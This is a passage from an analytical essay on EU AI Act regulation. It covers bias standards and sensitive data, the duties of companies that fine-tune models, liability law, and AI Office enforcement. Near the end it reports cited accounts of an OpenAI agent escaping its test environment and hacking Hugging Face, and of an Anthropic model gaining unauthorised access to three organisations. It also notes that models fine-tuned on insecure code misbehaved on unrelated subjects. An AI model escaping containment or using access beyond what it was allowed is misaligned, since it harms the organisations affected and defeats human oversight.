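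It is also unclear why an employer should have more authority than a standards committee. The employer knows the job and the applicants, but nobody elected it either, and it has a financial interest in the result. Under the proposal, rejected applicants could see the evidence, but the employer could still overrule them. Laux and colleagues let each standard determine who may request information, and they do not explain whose view prevails when these people disagree. Their argument is more convincing for courts and regulators, which have legal authority to decide, than for private companies.

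If an employer chooses badly, applicants can sue or complain to an authority. Disclosure would help them prove discrimination by showing how the system performs. But these remedies usually come after someone has lost a job, which is why Malgieri and Pasquale proposed licensing. Without a minimum level of protection in the standards, two employers could use the same software in opposite ways and both claim to have followed the proper procedure.

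The proposal also faces a legal obstacle because, as Laux and colleagues acknowledge, its disclosures go beyond what the draft Act required. *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on algorithmic fairness and EU discrimination law, notes that standard-setters must work within the law they are implementing. If the Act required tests only of the data that goes into a system, for example, a standard could not necessarily demand tests of the system's decisions. Broad public disclosure would therefore probably require an amendment to the Act, especially as authorities now keep the provider's technical file confidential.

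Disclosure does not entirely remove value judgements from standards, because someone has to decide which tests providers run. If the table had shown only selection rates, Rule 2 would have looked perfectly fair. Requiring a wide range of tests reduces this problem but creates more paperwork. The third pathway still seems better than the second. The provider or its customer makes the difficult choice under both, but other people can see the evidence for it only under the third.

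### Using sensitive data to find bias

To fill in the table, someone must know which group each applicant belongs to. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025), which covers the Act as adopted, explains why this created a problem under the GDPR.

Deleting ethnicity from the data does not prevent ethnic bias, because other information can stand in for it. In van Bekkum's example, based on a real Dutch audit, a government agency looks for students who falsely claim to live away from home to get a larger grant. Its system uses their type of education, their age and how far they live from their parents, which all look neutral. To test whether these correlate with ethnicity, or together predict it, the agency needs to know the students' ethnicity. Public statistics by postcode would not be enough, because they describe the whole population, not the students who receive grants.

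The GDPR generally prohibits the use of sensitive data. Of the six characteristics that EU discrimination directives protect, four (disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation) are sensitive data under the GDPR, while age and gender are not. An organisation can ask for explicit consent, but van Bekkum says it often cannot obtain valid consent. A job applicant, for instance, may not feel free to refuse.

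Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It did not cover the employers and agencies that use the systems, although their applicants may differ from the people in the provider's data. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Article 4a already applies, so providers can begin testing for bias before the postponed high-risk duties take effect.

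According to the online guide *Article 10 data and data governance*, an organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if alternatives such as synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It must protect the data, not share it with others, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

The extension makes local decisions more realistic, because an employer can now test a system on its own applicants. It also means that many more organisations may hold records of people's religion or ethnicity. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists three objections: storing the data is itself a risk, organisations could misuse it, and having it does not guarantee a fair system. The ban on sharing limits the first two dangers, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning a test on the original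 records, so they must largely trust the organisation's reported results.

### The case for standards, and their delay

Technical standards are still needed, despite these objections. Laux and colleagues themselves begin with a case in which a lack of standards did harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built many AI tools to diagnose the disease or predict its course, but reviews found that none made a real difference. One cause was that hospitals and researchers recorded data in different ways, which made it hard to combine the data or check it for bias.

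Standards also give companies legal certainty. Without them, each provider must guess what "appropriate" accuracy means and hope a regulator agrees. This is hardest for small firms, which cannot easily pay for legal and technical advice. Common tests let buyers compare products, and specialists are better placed than legislators to design them. These are good reasons to let technical bodies decide how to measure an error rate, but much weaker reasons to let them decide how high the rate may be.

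These benefits have been delayed because CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline, which was also one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that in October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026. One measure lets them publish a draft directly after a favourable enquiry vote, which saves time but gives critics fewer chances to contest the text.

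The first standard, EN 18286, is a general standard on quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its systems in line with the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and applied as a harmonised standard from 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to draft the standard, welcomed it as a way to turn legal requirements into processes that people can verify.

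A management standard is also the kind of document Laux and colleagues expected. It can require a provider to have a procedure for handling bias, but a sound procedure could lead to either of the two hiring rules. The standards on data and bias will be a better test of their prediction.

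## The case for dividing duties among those who build and adapt AI

Most companies that sell products based on a general-purpose AI model adapt a model that another company trained, sometimes by writing a few instructions and sometimes by training it further on their own data. If the product defames someone or gives dangerous advice, the fault may lie with the developer, the company that adapted the model, or both. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that each company's duties should match what it contributed, an arrangement they call "federated compliance".

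### What the Act asks of model providers

Article 53 contains the basic duties on documentation, copyright, training content and information for companies that build on the model. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need only meet the duties on copyright and training content, unless the model poses systemic risk.

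The Act does not set a minimum size for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest a threshold of 10²³ training operations for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above the threshold does not count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

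Article 55 sets extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk, such as testing the models and reporting serious incidents. The AI Office counts it as a serious incident if someone steals a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or if the model copies them out itself.

A provider can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The AI Office then mainly checks whether the provider keeps to the code, and may count doing so in the provider's favour when setting a fine. Providers that don't follow the code must explain their own methods and can expect more questions. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity.

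*The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* finds many unclear points, tensions and contradictions in these provisions. Hacker and Holweg concentrate on one gap, the lack of a rule on who is responsible after one company changes another's model.

### From prompting to distillation

Hacker and Holweg arrange the ways of adapting a model by how far they change it:

| Change | What the company does | Hacker and Holweg's usual verdict |
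|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | Writes instructions for an unmodified model | Minor |
| **Settings** | Adjusts controls such as "temperature", which makes answers more or less random | Minor |
| **Retrieval** | Has the model consult chosen documents when it answers | Minor |
| **Custom assistant** | Combines instructions and retrieval, using the developer's tools | Minor |
| **Fine-tuning** | Trains the model further on new data, which changes its parameters | Depends on the amount of training and the data |
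| **Training on feedback** | Trains the model towards answers that people or another AI prefer | Substantial |
| **Distillation** | Trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one | A new model |

These judgments have exceptions because a shallow change can still be dangerous. Hacker and Holweg would treat an instruction to produce hate speech as a potentially substantial modification, even though it does not change the model's parameters. They would treat a system that retrieves documents from a nuclear oversight agency the same way.

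### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company can become a provider in several ways that have little to do with modification. If it builds a model into a product, it becomes the provider of an AI system, though not of the model. If its HR department uses ChatGPT to assess a few job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check the results by hand. Hacker and Holweg also think that a company takes on a model provider's duties by putting its own name on someone else's model. They say it could avoid this by using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT", but that seems too lenient, since an invented name can also be a trademark.

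Fine-tuning is harder because Article 25, which moves duties from one company to another, covers only high-risk systems. The best guidance is in Recital 109, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which says that a provider's duties after a modification should extend only to the change. Hacker and Holweg infer that whoever makes a large enough change becomes a provider. Otherwise a company could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result, because the original developer did not make the change and an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system. This is a good reason to have such a rule, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. The Commission has nevertheless reached the same basic conclusion, so the practical dispute is about how large the change must be.

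Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' "indicative criterion" is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Hacker and Holweg's "compute and consequence scanning" test keeps the one-third threshold and adds a risk review. The company first compares the two amounts of computation. Regardless of the result, it then considers how the modified model could fail and whom this would affect. For this it uses an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. If the review finds a major new or increased risk, the company becomes a provider even if the modification falls below the threshold.

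Their main evidence for the second step is that a little training can greatly change a model. They cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained to write insecure computer code also behaved badly on unrelated subjects.

They apply the test to several cases. In one, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports about misconduct at an organisation, and the model then falsely accuses a named person who works there. They consider this a substantial modification because a review would have revealed the personal data. In another, a company's maintenance assistant consults an outdated manual and a worker gets hurt. They would not treat the company as a model provider, because testing the model would not reveal that the manual was wrong, and they leave the case to negligence law.

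Hacker and Holweg's article discusses the Commission's consultation draft of April 2025, not the final guidelines. The law firm Orrick confirms in its *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the final guidelines keep the one-third threshold. Hacker and Holweg also objected that the draft treated models that only write code as too narrow to regulate. The final version counts code as text and no longer gives this example.

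The final version also omits a rule they had welcomed, which would have made a modifier responsible if its training raised the combined total above 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a company adds 2×10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 9×10²⁴. The total exceeds the threshold for systemic risk, but the company's addition is only 22% of the original computation, so the remaining criterion does not make it a provider.

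### Illustration: a small change with a new danger

In a hypothetical example, a company takes a model trained with 3×10²⁴ operations and fine-tunes it with another 3×10²² to offer emotional support. None of the fine-tuning conversations involve a person in crisis, and the adapted model sometimes gives harmful advice to suicidal users.

| | Commission's criterion | Hacker and Holweg's test |
|---|---|---|
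| **Threshold** | One third of 3×10²⁴, or 1×10²⁴ | The same |
| **Computation added** | 3×10²², or 1% of the original | The same |
| **Risk review** | None | Finds a serious new danger |
| **Result** | The company is not a model provider | The company is a model provider |

The European Commission could in principle depart from its criterion, which is only indicative. But its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they pass one third, so a company could reasonably rely on that threshold alone.

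The guidelines set a fallback threshold for companies that cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took. For a model without systemic risk, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3×10²². The company in the example falls just below this threshold as well. If it had used 4×10²², it would become a provider only if it did not know the original figure.

Hacker and Holweg's test gives the better answer here, but classifying the company as a model provider would achieve less than it seems to. The company would have to document its change and deal with copyright in the data it added, but nothing in Article 53 would make the chatbot safer. Article 55 might make it safer, but the total computation is far below the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and Hacker and Holweg would apply that article only where the change creates a systemic risk.

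They propose legislation to address this problem. Companies that make substantial changes would have to assess the risks before release, without taking on all the duties of a model provider. Companies that make minor changes would only have to review the likely consequences and keep a record.

### A number or a risk review

A numerical threshold has advantages. A company can work out its status before it starts training, two companies that do the same thing get the same answer, and the AI Office can check the result against computing records. But the threshold measures only computation, and the most worrying changes may need very little of it. Removing a model's safeguards, for instance, can take far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

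A risk review looks at the right thing, but it depends on the judgement of a company that has an interest in finding no major risk. Hacker and Holweg do not define "major". They generally require "truly catastrophic" consequences for retrieval systems, but think skewed data that leads to discrimination in car insurance could be enough for fine-tuning.

The review may also miss the effect used to justify it. Few people listing the risks of training a model on insecure code would have predicted bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Testing the model finds such problems more reliably. The amount of computation used is therefore a poor basis for deciding who must test for danger, though it is a sensible one for deciding who files documents.

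### Testing the original and the modified model

Hacker and Holweg want the developer to test the original model with standard benchmarks and the modifier to test its version in the setting where people will use it. The modifier should also run the same tests on both versions and compare the results.

Suppose the original model in the example gives harmful advice in 2 of 1,000 test conversations, and the modified model does so in 40 of 1,000. The fine-tuning caused most of the problem, so the company that did it is mainly responsible. If both models fail 40 times, the original model's developer is responsible. If the original fails 20 times and the modified model 40, both companies contributed, and an injured person could hold either of them liable for the whole loss.

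This works only if someone still has the original model, which developers may have updated or withdrawn. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary database where developers would deposit reference copies, without the training data. A separate register would describe modified versions. If a developer stayed out of the database, courts would presume that its model was at fault until the developer showed otherwise, for example by giving evidence confidentially to a neutral third party. They accept that this presumption would need new legislation.

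The database would make it easier to assign blame, but it would also put the parameters of many valuable models in one place. The AI Office treats the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, so developers would have good reason to refuse to submit theirs. Letting an approved tester run the original model on the developer's own computers would provide much of the same evidence with less risk.

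Hacker and Holweg recognise that full testing could be prohibitive for small firms. A small firm that mainly customises existing models could review the consequences, follow a code of conduct and fill in standard templates. Its size would not reduce its liability if the product hurt someone.

### Liability for modified models

Liability law also divides responsibility, by deciding who pays after harm occurs. Malgieri and Pasquale thought such remedies came too late, but the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand.

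The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to cover software, including AI, and gave member states until December 2026 to bring their laws into line. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market is also treated as a manufacturer, but it can escape liability for defects in parts it did not change.

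Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should take the meaning of "substantial modification" from the AI Act, so that a "new provider" is also a "new manufacturer". One definition for both laws would be simpler for companies. The Act's definition fits models awkwardly, though, because it refers to the conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which models do not undergo.

The match also depends on which test decides who is a provider. If courts borrowed the Commission's one-third threshold, the emotional support company would not count as a manufacturer, and a bereaved family would have to prove that the company was careless. The guidelines state that they do not apply to liability law, so a court could hold the company liable as a manufacturer even though the Commission does not consider it a provider. That would protect the family better than strictly following the threshold.

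National law covers many other harms, including defamation and discrimination. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them. They expect courts to treat chatbots similarly and to hold companies that adapt models to the same standard.

Beatriz Botero Arcila's 2024 CLSR article, *AI liability in Europe*, uses economic analysis to explain why the AI Act needs liability law alongside it. The Act gives injured people few ways to seek redress, and regulation alone may not give everyone involved enough reason to take care. She focuses particularly on systems that a person supervises. If a car on autopilot hits someone, the manufacturer or the safety driver might be responsible. If a hiring tool discriminates while an HR professional is checking its output, responsibility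 might fall on the developer, the employer or the professional. Hacker and Holweg's comparison of two models cannot settle such cases because it does not show whether a supervisor should have caught the error.

Botero Arcila examined the proposals for a revised Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive together. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law. Hacker and Holweg call the withdrawal potentially hasty and want the directive revived. Without it, someone who suffers discrimination or defamation may have to prove which of several companies was at fault, often without access to the models involved.

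Claudio Novelli and colleagues, including Hacker, examine liability together with privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity in their 2024 CLSR article, *Generative AI in EU law*. They identify gaps in how EU law deals with generative models.

### The burden of overlapping duties

Federated compliance is also open to the objection that overlapping duties burden firms. Hacker, Kilian and Costas discuss this objection outside the journal, in a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. For example, a small firm that fine-tunes a chatbot on an insurer's past decisions about car insurance must tell users that they are talking to a machine, comply with data protection law and avoid discrimination. Under Hacker and Holweg's test, it might also become a model provider and have to keep documents and write a copyright policy.

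They answer that the same work can serve several purposes. A record of how the two models performed could help the firm satisfy the AI Office and defend itself in court. This reduces duplication, but someone still has to do and pay for the testing.

However, when discussing models that write code, they also argue that regulation should fall on the developer, because one company can then fix a problem at its source instead of leaving a thousand others to fix it. That reasoning favours light duties for modifiers, except where a modifier creates a danger the developer could not foresee. A short review for everyone and full testing for the few dangerous cases would address both concerns, provided the review reliably identifies those cases.

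### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require changes, and the Commission can order a model off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

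The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the supervision before then as very cooperative. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers and covered safety and copyright.

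The most serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, while an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office demanded information after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had said in September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

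Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December. Formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*.

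Both companies developed the models involved, so these cases will not settle when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider.
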